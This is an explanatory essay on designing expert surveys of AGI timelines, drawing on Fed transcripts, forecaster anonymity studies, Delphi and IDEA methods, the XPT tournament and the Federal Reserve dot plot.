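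After 1993, newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics in the first main part of the meeting, a review of the economy that members prepare for over several weeks. In the second main part, which Greenspan opened with his view of what to do, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity seems to have made them prepare more for meetings and disagree less during them.

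To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics influenced what colleagues talked about. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the benefit from better preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity. This supports openness, but influence over topics is an indirect measure. A new member could get everyone talking about the labour market without ever openly disagreeing with the chairman about it. The study also did not test whether the committee set better interest rates.

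Members might also have had their real arguments in private, before the meeting. Greenspan visited other governors in their offices in the week before a meeting. But the presidents of the regional banks worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks, and Hansen and colleagues found stronger results for the presidents alone.

A survey may be able to keep the better preparation without the conformity, because the two appeared in different parts of the meeting. The board member could ask for figures and written reasons before anyone hears the chief executive's view, and tell panellists that others will read the reasons without the names. Keeping the answers out of the newspapers would not be enough, because panellists may also hold back in front of colleagues who can affect their careers. Years before the transcripts came out, Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed,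 remarked that a young, career-minded bank president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

### Named and unnamed economic forecasters

Publicity seems to have made committee members more alike, but it can drive professional forecasters apart, because they have a commercial reason to stand out. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied the forecasts that Business Week printed under economists' names each year. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) gives the main figures. Among 118 economists between 1971 and 1992, each extra ten years of experience went with a growth forecast 0.22 percentage points further from the average, which is a large gap when growth is often 2% or 3%. These bolder forecasts were also less accurate. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little, while 11 who founded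 firms under their own names moved sharply away from the average.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) showed how this could happen even if all the forecasters believed the same thing. Its model resembles Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasting contest, with publicity as the shared prize, except that employers also pay for accuracy.

Suppose 25 commentators care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who correctly name the year AGI arrives. They all put 20% on 2029, 40% on 2030 and 40% on 2031. If they all say 2030, each has a 40% chance of getting one twenty-fifth of the publicity. The first to switch to 2029 has a 20% chance of getting all of it. Commentators keep switching until five say 2029, ten say 2030 and ten say 2031, when nobody can gain by switching again. A reader would think the commentators disagree, although they all hold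 the same view.

The model fits twenty years of named forecasts from a newsletter, *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Banks and industrial companies, which need accurate forecasts for their own decisions, stayed closest to the average forecast, and independent forecasters strayed furthest. Laster and colleagues found that the average forecast beat all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records, so straying usually made forecasts less accurate.

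The Survey of Professional Forecasters hides names partly to remove these incentives. Croushore (1993) explains in *Introducing* that an economist can contradict her firm's official position or give an extreme forecast without worrying about the consequences. When Stark (1997) repeated Lamont's test on this survey in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark pointed to a difference in method between the two surveys. Anonymity may explain the contradictory results, but the comparison can't establish this because it was not an experiment in which only anonymity varied.

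Direct tests for herding in the anonymous survey have given conflicting results. Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, found that forecasters exaggerated their differences except at the shortest horizon, where they herded. But Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that such tests can give false alarms when forecasters ignore each other and make separate errors. In data from 1981 to 2013, one test suggested about 60% of inflation forecasters herded, while another suggested about half did the opposite. Clements concluded that the data did not support herding.

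In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) looked for a different sign of strategy. Forecasters who want to stand out should give too little weight to information that everyone has, such as the survey's last published average, and too much to their own. The anonymous forecasters did this. Gemmi and Valchev attribute it to the same people also answering surveys that print their names and, for convenience, sending the same numbers to both. They estimate that the forecasters' real beliefs are 20% to 80% less spread out than their answers. The Fed's internal staff forecasts, which become public only after five years, showed no such bias.

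The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who trust their own models too much would produce a similar pattern even if they didn't care about publicity. The Fed's forecasts also come from a single institution, which may differ from about 40 separate forecasters in other ways besides incentives. If Gemmi and Valchev are right, hiding names did not help much, because the respondents had already chosen their numbers for an audience that knew who they were. A researcher who has said 2029 on several podcasts may well write 2029 on an anonymous form too. An organiser can ask panellists whether they have published a forecast and compare the two groups.

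### Working out who gave an answer

Readers can often identify a respondent without seeing a name. Suppose the 25 researchers work in three teams, and the organiser wants to publish the average of the median years for each combination of team and seniority. If a combination contains only one researcher, the published average is that researcher's own answer, and anyone who knows the teams can tell whose it is.

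| Team | Senior | Junior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Safety | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 19 | 25 |

Ines is the only senior member of the safety team, so the average for that cell is her own answer. Each of the two senior infrastructure researchers can also work out the other's answer by doubling their cell's average and subtracting their own answer.

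One remedy is a minimum cell size. If the organiser publishes nothing for groups of fewer than five, the report omits all three senior cells. Readers can still recover them by subtraction. If the report gives an average of 2031.5 for the whole safety team of eight and 2031 for its seven junior members, readers can again work out Ines's answer, which is 8 × 2031.5 − 7 × 2031 = 2035. A safer report would give averages by team and by seniority but never for combinations of the two. The smallest group would then have six people.

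Cell sizes don't protect someone with an unusual answer. If a researcher has told colleagues that AGI is at least forty years away, a lone dot at 2070 identifies him to them. The Fed's unnamed dots carry the same risk. The organiser can group the latest dates as "2050 or later" if several people gave dates in that range. Written reasons can also identify people through a favourite phrase or a reference to a particular project, so the organiser may need to paraphrase them.

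The July letter limited this risk by showing only an employer beside each anonymous entry, although many named entries also had job titles. A title such as "head of safety" would have identified an anonymous signatory from Anthropic, who could otherwise be any of several thousand people.

### Accountability without names

Croushore also reports that some economists think anonymous forecasters may be less accurate, because they can't take credit for good forecasts or be blamed for bad ones. The Fed transcripts give this view some support, since newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly once they knew outsiders would read what they said.

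An organiser can partly answer it by attaching accuracy scores to the codes used in place of names. Ines can then learn privately how accurate she has been, and the board member can learn that 4817 has a good record without knowing who 4817 is. The scores give readers a reason to trust one forecaster over another, but they don't give Ines a public reputation to protect, and the organiser can't yet score her forecast for 2035.

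Names could also be released later. The transcripts show that a delay doesn't remove the pressure, because committee members changed their behaviour even though publication was five years away. A longer delay might weaken the pressure to conform, but it might also weaken the incentive to prepare, and we can't tell from a single five-year delay which would fade faster.

If forecasters could choose whether to reveal their names once the results were known, those who had done well would come forward and the rest would stay silent. Laster and colleagues describe something similar in the business press, which celebrates the year's best forecaster and has little reason to mention the worst. A forecaster who can claim her successes and hide her failures has little to lose by gambling on a bold date. The organiser should therefore set the rule for releasing names before the first round and apply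 it to everyone.

Even with perfect anonymity, Ines would still know that the chief executive said 2028. Hiding her name can remove only the part of that date's influence, if any, that comes from fear of exposure. With a large enough panel, an organiser could measure that part by asking a randomly chosen half to answer under their names and the other half under codes. If the half using codes still clustered around 2028, fear of exposure could not be the reason.

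## Rounds of feedback and revision in the Delphi method

Hiding names lets Ines disagree safely, but it doesn't tell the other panellists what she knows. She may have heard that a large data centre will open two years late, while the colleague who answered 2028 may have seen a promising new training method. The organiser of a Delphi survey passes such reasons on between rounds, but usually alongside numbers, and panellists can move toward a number without learning anything.

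### One survey, step by step

With the board member's panel of 25, a Delphi survey could go like this:

1. The organiser sends everyone the same question, with a definition of the event. Ines privately gives her 10%, 50% and 90% years and writes a few lines explaining them.
2. The organiser works out the median and quartiles of the panel's 25 median years. She also sorts the reasons into those for earlier and later dates, and rewords any that would give away their author.
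3. Ines reads the summary and answers again. She might move to 2033 because of the training method, or stay at 2035 and explain why she doubts that the method will work at scale. The organiser keeps both answers.
4. The organiser either stops or sends out a new summary, which includes the panel's replies to the first set of reasons.

The organiser should choose the stopping rule before the first round. If she continues until the panel agrees, she won't know whether persuasion or pressure produced the agreement. It is safer to fix the number of rounds at two or three, or to stop when few people are still changing their answers, even if those answers are far apart. In *Delphi*, Dalkey describes a typical exercise in which organisers feed back the median and quartiles but do not push for unanimity.

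People also change their answers because they have thought about the question again. The organiser could separate this from the effect of the feedback by asking a few randomly chosen panellists to answer twice without seeing a summary.

### How agreement can grow without accuracy

Suppose a smaller panel of five gives median years of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2055. The organiser sends out only the median of these, 2032. The two forecasters with the latest years feel uneasy about being so far from it, and each moves halfway toward it, to 2036 and 2043.5. The range of answers shrinks from 27 years to 15.5.

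| | First round | Two latest move halfway to the median | Two earliest accept an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040, 2055 | 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036, 2043.5 | 2032, 2034, 2035, 2040, 2055 |
| Range | 27 years | 15.5 years | 23 years |
| Median | 2032 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Mean | 2037 | 2033.9 | 2039.2 |

The panel looks much more certain, but its median is unchanged and therefore no more accurate. If the true date is 2050, both panelists who changed their estimates are now further from it. The mean is now three years earlier, though nobody has offered an argument for an earlier date.

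This would happen however many rounds the organiser ran. In a panel with an odd number of members, the median stays the same if members only move part of the way toward it. It changes only if the middle member changes their estimate or someone crosses to the other side of the median, and members who are shown only the median have no reason to cross it.

An argument can give the whole panel information that only one member had. In the last column of the table, the two earliest forecasters read that the power grid will delay new data centres, and change their answers to 2034 and 2035. The median moves three years later, while the range barely narrows. The new median is better only if the argument is sound. Convergence is a poor way to compare the two surveys, because the panel converged more in the other one, where nobody learned anything.

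### What to show the panel

A forecaster who answered 2055 and sees only the panel's median of 2032 knows that her answer is 23 years later than the median, but not whether anyone shares her doubts. If she also sees the quartiles, here 2030 and 2040, she learns something about the spread and can see that her answer falls outside the middle half of the panel.

Some organisers have invited respondents whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or re-evaluate them, a practice Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. This brings out the arguments for unusual views, which the panel most needs to hear. But a forecaster whose answer of 2055 is outside the range then has to write a justification to keep it, while one inside the range at 2032 can simply repeat his. The easiest way for her to avoid the work is to move inside the range. An organiser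 can remove this imbalance by asking everyone for reasons.

If panellists see every answer without names, the forecaster who said 2055 can see that someone else said 2040 and that the other three answers are close together. She may find it easier to keep her estimate if she isn't alone. But a full list can also weaken anonymity. If the chief executive is known to favour 2028, panellists may guess who gave that answer and treat it differently.

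The organiser can also send reasons without any numbers. Panellists then have no figure to move toward, so one who changes her answer has to decide for herself how much the argument should change it. This takes longer, and it gives the organiser more influence because she decides how to sort and word the reasons. She also has to remove dates from them, since a comment such as "the 2028 people are ignoring the power grid" reveals other panellists' forecasts.

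### RAND's first studies

Dalkey and Helmer worked with seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They asked each to take the role of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. Between questionnaires, the experimenters interviewed them and passed on facts that some had requested and considerations that others had raised.

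The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. After the experimenters made some corrections, the final estimates ran from 167 to 360, or about 2 to 1. Nobody could check the answer, so the study shows that the procedure can produce agreement but not that it produces accurate estimates. Dalkey and Helmer also acknowledged that they had inevitably led the experts to some extent by choosing what information to supply.

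Gordon and Helmer used more people and a more standard procedure in their long-range survey of 1963 and 1964. Their science panel first suggested possible breakthroughs, which Gordon and Helmer trimmed to 49. In the second questionnaire, panellists spread their probability for each item over several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist thought the breakthrough was 50% likely to have happened. They judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten items, and selected 17 of the other 39 for further questions. Anyone whose date fell outside a stated range had to explain why. The last questionnaire presented the majority view on each remaining item, along with a minority view and the reasons for it.

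Across the questions that several panels answered more than once, the distance between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of what it had been. This probably overstates how much the procedure reduces disagreement. Gordon and Helmer had dropped some questions on which the panel disagreed widely and which they thought less important, so the figure leaves out questions on which the panel might have stayed divided. They had also reworded many of the remaining questions, and some panellists had left while others joined. Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of the narrowing came from feedback.

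Rewording a question could change the forecasts dramatically. The median date for "popular use of personality control drugs" was 2050. When the question was reworded to specify widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to change personality, the median fell to 2000, and after one more round it was 1983. Feedback about other people's dates can't easily explain a shift of 67 years. Some panellists had probably understood the original question differently.

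Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never" or gave no date. They then asked when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they specified that "understand" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also told the panel about a minority argument for an earlier date, that researchers would soon solve problems such as general pattern recognition. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

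No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000. General-purpose models that could read printed questions and diagrams arrived only in the 2020s, so the final median was more than thirty years too early. The upper quartile of the previous round, 2025, was roughly right. In the last round the panel narrowed its interquartile range from 40 years to 16, excluding the dates that turned out to be right. The clearer wording may have justified some of this change, since it made the task sound easier, but a reader who took the narrower range as a sign of better knowledge would have been misled.

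The panels also expected automatic translating machines by 1984. The European Commission had been using one since 1976, but people had to correct its drafts. Fluent machine translation for the general public came in the 2010s.

Some other forecasts were more accurate. The science panel's final median for correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes was 2000, and that year doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had corrected an inherited immune disorder in infants. The forecast of artificial organs also came true, according to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020). But the panels also expected a permanent moon base by 1984, and they put the world's population in 2000 at 5.1 billion, when it was about 6.1 billion.

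Even after the forecasts narrowed, the quartiles were on average about as far apart as the median date was from the time of the survey, so a median 20 years away typically came with quartiles 20 years apart. An organiser should therefore be suspicious if a modern panel's median for AGI is 15 years away and its quartiles are only four years apart after feedback, unless its members can explain what they learned.

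### Tests against other methods

Researchers have mostly tested whether feedback makes people more accurate by using questions with known answers. In experiments reported in 1969, Dalkey asked students to estimate quantities he could look up in reference books. Anonymous feedback improved the group's answer more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse.

He also found that how much people revised depended on their distance from the median and from the truth. Feedback is useful because of the link with distance from the truth, as it was in Becker's equal networks. On a question about AGI, however, a forecaster can't easily tell that she knows less than the others, and may revise only because she is far from the median.

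The best-known summary of such tests is Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They counted 16 comparisons between Delphi and a simple statistical combination of people's separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five cases, less accurate in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured group methods.

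These counts favour Delphi, but they weight small and large experiments equally and don't measure the size of the gain. Rowe and Wright also pointed out that most of the experiments were poor imitations of a real Delphi survey. Participants were typically students answering general-knowledge questions, and the only feedback they saw was a median or a range. A panel of real experts who exchange reasons might do better, because its members have more to teach each other.

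In a later, more direct comparison, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) had 227 people answer ten factual questions that required percentages, using face-to-face meetings, Delphi or one of two other methods. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched the meetings on eight questions and was more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than combining the separate answers that people had given beforehand. For the board member, this suggests that a Delphi survey is unlikely to be either less accurate or much more accurate than a meeting.

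Rowe and Wright tested different kinds of feedback in an experiment published in 1996. Some people saw other participants' reasons, some saw statistics, and some answered again without feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to do so.

Giving reasons along with the numbers may not be enough to get this benefit. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) showed forecasters the opinions of other panellists, with or without the reasons behind them. In both cases, the majority's opinion had the strongest influence on whether people changed their minds. An organiser who sends out a median above two pages of comments may find that most people read only the median. She could send the reasons first, collect revised answers, and only then show the numbers. If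 the answers change mostly after she shows the numbers, the panel is converging for reasons other than the arguments.

### The critics and the replies

Sackman's 1974 report for RAND called for an end to conventional Delphi, and his 1975 book *Delphi Critique* brought his case to a wider audience. He argued that organisers chose experts unsystematically, and that the experts' answers usually could not be told apart from those of laypeople. In his view, organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, and the consensus they reported was "manipulated group suggestion".

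The last charge is the most serious for anyone using rounds, and Woudenberg's *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991) supports it. His review of the quantitative studies found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, or that panels converged because information had reached everyone. The data suggested that they converged mainly because the statistical summary put pressure on people to conform.

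Some evidence from practice also supported the critics. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. Eight years later, the forecasts looked too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

Goldschmidt (1975) defended Delphi, accepting that many people had run the surveys badly but arguing that this was no reason to condemn the method. Coates (1975) thought that Sackman had misunderstood Delphi's purpose, which is to provide considered judgement on questions that science can't yet answer. The method's inventors had contributed to the confusion. Daye recounts that they first saw Delphi as a technique, then presented it as a scientific method, and later came to think of it as a tool.

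In a related defence, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, an essay published at a research institute near Vienna, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, rather than by how much uncertainty they contain. By this standard, a panel whose final dates range from 2028 to 2055 may have succeeded if its members now know that they agree about what AGI means and disagree about whether current training methods can reach it.

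This defence is reasonable, but if Delphi's purpose is to sort out kinds of uncertainty, an organiser has no grounds for presenting a narrow final range as a sign that the forecast is reliable. Gordon and Helmer had been more careful than many of their imitators. They wrote that feedback exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" and listed the comparison of social pressure with persuasive reasoning as a subject for further research.

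Woudenberg and the later review by Rowe and Wright both found no good evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured methods. They differ mainly over whether it beats a plain average, and the count of 12 to two in Delphi's favor is hard to dismiss. But most of those results come from questions that people could partly answer from general knowledge. The results support using a second round but don't show whether it would help in forecasting dates decades away.

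### The IDEA protocol

In classic Delphi the panellists never speak to each other. A panellist who doesn't understand a colleague's objection has to write a comment and wait for the next round, perhaps for weeks. The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed for environmental and other risk questions, lets panellists talk to each other between making two private estimates. Its name stands for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate.

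In the first step, each person researches the question and privately gives an answer with reasons. For a quantity such as the number of researchers a company will employ in 2030, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the range first is meant to stop people from settling on a best guess and adding a little on each side.

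A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the members discuss them in a meeting, on a call or in writing. They share evidence, challenge each other's reasoning and look for differences in how they read the question, but they don't try to agree. Afterwards each person privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They recruited 76 people with varying expertise, divided them at random into eight groups, and asked them to forecast 14 physical and biological outcomes that the researchers could check later. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals. Discussion cleared up misunderstandings about the questions, and both individuals and groups made better estimates the second time.

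This is closer to real forecasting than a quiz is, because nobody could look up the answers. But every group held a discussion, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from having a second try. The outcomes also became known soon afterwards, which is not true of most AI timeline forecasts.

The discussion can also bring back the problems of face-to-face meetings, especially on a call, where people can recognise each other's voices. Ines gives her second estimate privately, so she doesn't have to state her final answer in front of her manager, but she has already heard the manager argue for 2028 and could still be influenced by it. In a company, it would be better to keep senior managers out of the discussion, or to hold it in writing under the panel's code numbers. A written discussion would be slower than a conversation, but people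 could still ask a question and get an answer the same day.

### MIT's Delphi survey on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest recent uses of Delphi in AI, covered risks rather than dates. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. Except when naming their top three concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about. To rate severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

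The first round ran in September 2025, the second in October and the third in November. In the later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymous comments, with a summary above them. In at least one example, an AI model wrote the summary. Using AI for this saves a great deal of work, but it can introduce the same error into everyone's answers, as a shared AI assistant can.

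Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell from the reported results whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. They have made their data public, which may allow someone else to work this out.

Two features of the survey would make such a calculation harder to interpret. To save time, the organisers pre-filled each expert's previous answers. An expert who left a rating unchanged may have reconsidered it or just clicked past it, so a small amount of movement would not prove that people held firm views. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds, and departures alone can make a panel converge. If the forecaster who said 2055 left the panel of five in the earlier example, the range would fall from 27 years to 12 without anyone changing an answer. As with Gordon and Helmer's question about war, only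 the people who answered both times can show real movement.

The experts did not reach general agreement. For ratings of who was vulnerable to each risk, Saeri and colleagues counted consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough experts chose the median itself. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that gap may come from the second condition. When the median is the top rating, at least half the panel must have chosen it, but the median can be in the middle of the scale even when most people chose higher or lower ratings.

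After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% if companies and governments took no new precautions. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about those with some history, such as cybercrime. AGI has no track record either, so an organiser asking when it will arrive should probably expect similar disagreement.

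### Four months of argument in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a much longer test of whether sharing reasons brings people's forecasts closer together. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in AI.

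The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers formed mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade each other and wrote up their arguments. In the last stage, each team read what another team had written before everyone made final forecasts. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as forecasts, so participants had a reason to explain their thinking properly.

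At the end, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The contrast with Dalkey and Helmer's study shows that feedback does not always make a panel converge. Their seven experts were estimating an unfamiliar quantity and had little reason to defend their first guesses. Many XPT participants had thought about AI risk for years, and each could find a large group who agreed with them. Karger and colleagues suggest that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about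 AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

The lack of movement does not show that either group was unreasonable. They may have started from very different assumptions about how often predicted disasters happen, which an argument about AI in particular would not change. Averaging 3% and 0.38% would hide the most useful result, that two well-informed groups heard each other's case and still disagreed.

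The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller project, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining why they disagreed. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the board member's panel splits in the same way between 2028 and 2055, a fourth or fifth round is unlikely to bring the two sides to agreement. Her organiser would do better to ask each side what it expects in the next two years that the other side does not.

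## The Federal Reserve's dot plot and its use for AI timelines

If a panel stays split between 2028 and 2055, the organiser has to show the board member the split, which a median would hide. A dot plot shows every answer, with one unnamed dot per forecaster. The US Federal Reserve has published dot plots since January 2012 to show where its policymakers think interest rates should go.

### How the Fed makes its chart

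All seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors and all twelve presidents of its regional banks submit projections, whether or not they have a vote that year, so a full chart has 19 dots for each date. According to the Federal Reserve's *FAQs*, they do this for the March, June, September and December meetings. The chart has a column for the end of the current year, one for each of the next two or three years, and one for the "longer run", meaning perhaps five or six years ahead.

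First versions are due on the Friday before the two-day meeting, and policymakers may revise them during it. The FAQs put the final deadline on the second morning. A staff memo, Meade (2020), *Recommended Changes to the Summary of Economic Projections*, proposed 7 p.m. the evening before, so that the Fed could publish all its charts together. (Ellen Meade had earlier co-written the study of dissent in the Fed's transcripts.)

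The Federal Reserve's *Guide to the Summary of Economic Projections* explains that each dot marks the interest rate one policymaker considers appropriate, given that person's own reading of the Fed's goals of maximum employment and stable prices. A policymaker who expects the committee to choose a different rate still puts her dot at the rate she would choose, so the dots are not forecasts of what the committee will do.

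In an AI survey that copied this feature, two respondents who agree about the technology could give dates two years apart because one assumes that governments will leave AI development alone and the other assumes a two-year pause. The organiser should tell everyone to make the same assumption, and should ask when AGI will arrive rather than when it ought to.

The dots also aren't fully independent estimates. Policymakers have seen the previous chart, and they can revise their dots after a day of discussion. They also all receive the same staff forecasts of inflation, growth and employment before each meeting, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). A survey organiser who wants independent answers should therefore chart those submitted before the meeting separately from the revised ones.

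The Fed has released older forecasts by individual members, and by 2010 researchers had those from 1992 to 1998. Policymakers therefore can't count on staying anonymous permanently, although neither the FAQs nor the guide gives a date for attaching names to the dots.

### The missing dot of 2026

The dot plot may not last much longer. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, submitted no interest-rate projection at the June meeting, so the chart had 18 dots instead of 19 (Saphir 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). According to Kim (2026, *미 연준, 2027년 금리 결정 7번만…10월 회의는 '전략 토론'*), he has not submitted one since. A task force is considering whether to keep the chart. Kim noticed that the revised 2027 calendar, which the Federal Reserve (2026) issued on 12 November, no longer has the asterisks that used to mark meetings with projections.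 Richter (2026, *Fed Holds Rates, but with 2 Dissenters*) thinks the December 2026 meeting may be the last with a dot plot.

Warsh complains that the Fed spent too much time announcing where policy was heading, and that these announcements then constrained its decisions. This matters less for a panel that only forecasts. But a company that published its researchers' forecast dates might also find it awkward to change its plans once investors had relied on those dates.

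Warsh's missing dot also shows how readers can identify people in an anonymous chart, since everyone knew that none of the 18 dots was the chair's. Votes can help identify people too, because the Fed publishes them by name. In October 2026, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted to raise the interest rate while everyone else voted to keep it unchanged. That meeting had no dot plot, but if it had, readers could have made a good guess that two of the higher dots were theirs.

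A habit can also identify someone. One policymaker left out the longer-run interest rate in June 2020, and one left it out in September. Readers would reasonably suspect that this was the same person, and a single speech explaining the omission would identify them. The chief executive's dot would be the easiest to recognise on the board member's panel, so it would be simpler to leave the chief executive off from the start than to have a dot disappear halfway through.

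### What the dots add to a median

In June 2026, nine policymakers projected at least one rate increase that year, up from none in March, according to Mint's *Five takeaways from Kevin Warsh’s first meeting as Fed chairman*. The other nine projected no increases. With an even number of dots, the Fed takes the average of the middle two, so the median fell between the two camps, possibly at a rate nobody had chosen. A nineteenth dot from Warsh would have put the median in one camp or the other. A reader who saw only the median would have missed the even split, which was obvious on the chart.

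The projections from September 2020, which accompany Meade's memo, show how a median can also hide outliers:

| End of year | Median interest rate | Lowest and highest dots |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.6% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 1.4% |

The median was the same for all four years, but at least one person thought the rate should be well above 1% by 2023. The San Francisco Fed's *The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023) found that disagreement usually grows in this way as forecasts look further ahead. A panel of AI experts would probably disagree more about the 2040s than about next year.

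The spread of the dots is a poor guide to how wrong they might all be. At the end of 2023 the Fed's rate was about 5.4%, four percentage points above the highest dot for that date in the September 2020 plot. Inflation had risen far more than policymakers expected, and they had raised rates to fight it. The San Francisco Fed found that disagreement had almost disappeared in the depths of the pandemic, so policymakers' projections were closest together shortly before rates rose far above them.

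Meade complained in the memo that the dot plot gets most of the attention but gives no information about uncertainty and risk. The Fed does ask policymakers about both. In March 2019, four policymakers thought the risks to their growth forecasts were mainly on the downside, and by June fourteen did. At the time, the Fed published these answers three weeks after each meeting, and journalists and investors mostly ignored them. Since December 2020, it has published them on the same day as the dots.

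The Fed also draws bands around its medians, using the average errors of forecasts over the previous 20 years. The organiser of an AGI survey can't do the same because so few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, and so has to ask panellists for their own ranges.

The chart also omits the reasons for each dot, so a reader can't tell whether a high dot reflects a worry about inflation or a belief that the economy can stand higher rates. It doesn't show which dots belong to the same person either. Suppose an AI panel's dots are at 2028, 2030 and 2032 in both spring and autumn. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps the people at 2028 and 2032 swapped positions. If each panellist kept the same code between rounds, the organiser could tell these cases apart and report how many people moved without publishing the codes.

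### Whether committee members herd

Policymakers may choose their numbers to influence one another even when the public can't see who gave which number. Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, looked for this in forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment that 18 members made between 1992 and 1998. These forecasts predate the dot plot, don't cover interest rates, and leave out the chair.

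Suppose a member expects inflation of 3%, while her colleagues' forecasts average 2.5%. If she submits 3%, inflation should be below her forecast about half the time. If she herds and submits 2.7%, it will be below her forecast less than half the time, and if she exaggerates the difference and submits 3.5%, more than half the time.

Rülke and Tillmann calculated this share for all forecasts above the average. For forecasts below the average, they calculated how often the outcome was higher than the forecast. They call the average of the two shares S. An S of 0.5 suggests honest forecasts, a lower value suggests herding, and a higher value suggests exaggeration.

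For inflation, S was 0.61 one quarter ahead and 0.65 three and five quarters ahead, which suggests exaggeration. For growth, it was 0.53, close enough to 0.5 that the difference could be chance. Rülke and Tillmann describe the unemployment forecasts as unbiased too, although S was 0.63 one quarter ahead.

The exaggeration came mainly from members who had no vote at the time. Their S for inflation was 0.64, against 0.57 for voters, though given the margins of error this gap could be chance. Tillmann (2010), in *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who wanted higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who wanted lower rates forecast less. Non-voters can affect the decision only by persuading other members, and an alarming forecast might help.

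Nakazono (2013), in *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members*, divided the members differently, into governors, who always vote, and everyone else. He compared their forecasts with the committee's previous consensus, whereas Rülke and Tillmann had used the current one. The governors' forecasts stayed close to the previous consensus, which he interprets as herding, while the other members' forecasts moved away from it. Nakazono suggests that governors wanted to show Congress forecasts consistent with the Fed's policy, and that the other members wanted to influence the debate.

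Both studies found that members with less formal power exaggerated. Their results differ on whether the more powerful members herd, possibly because the studies used different groups and benchmarks.

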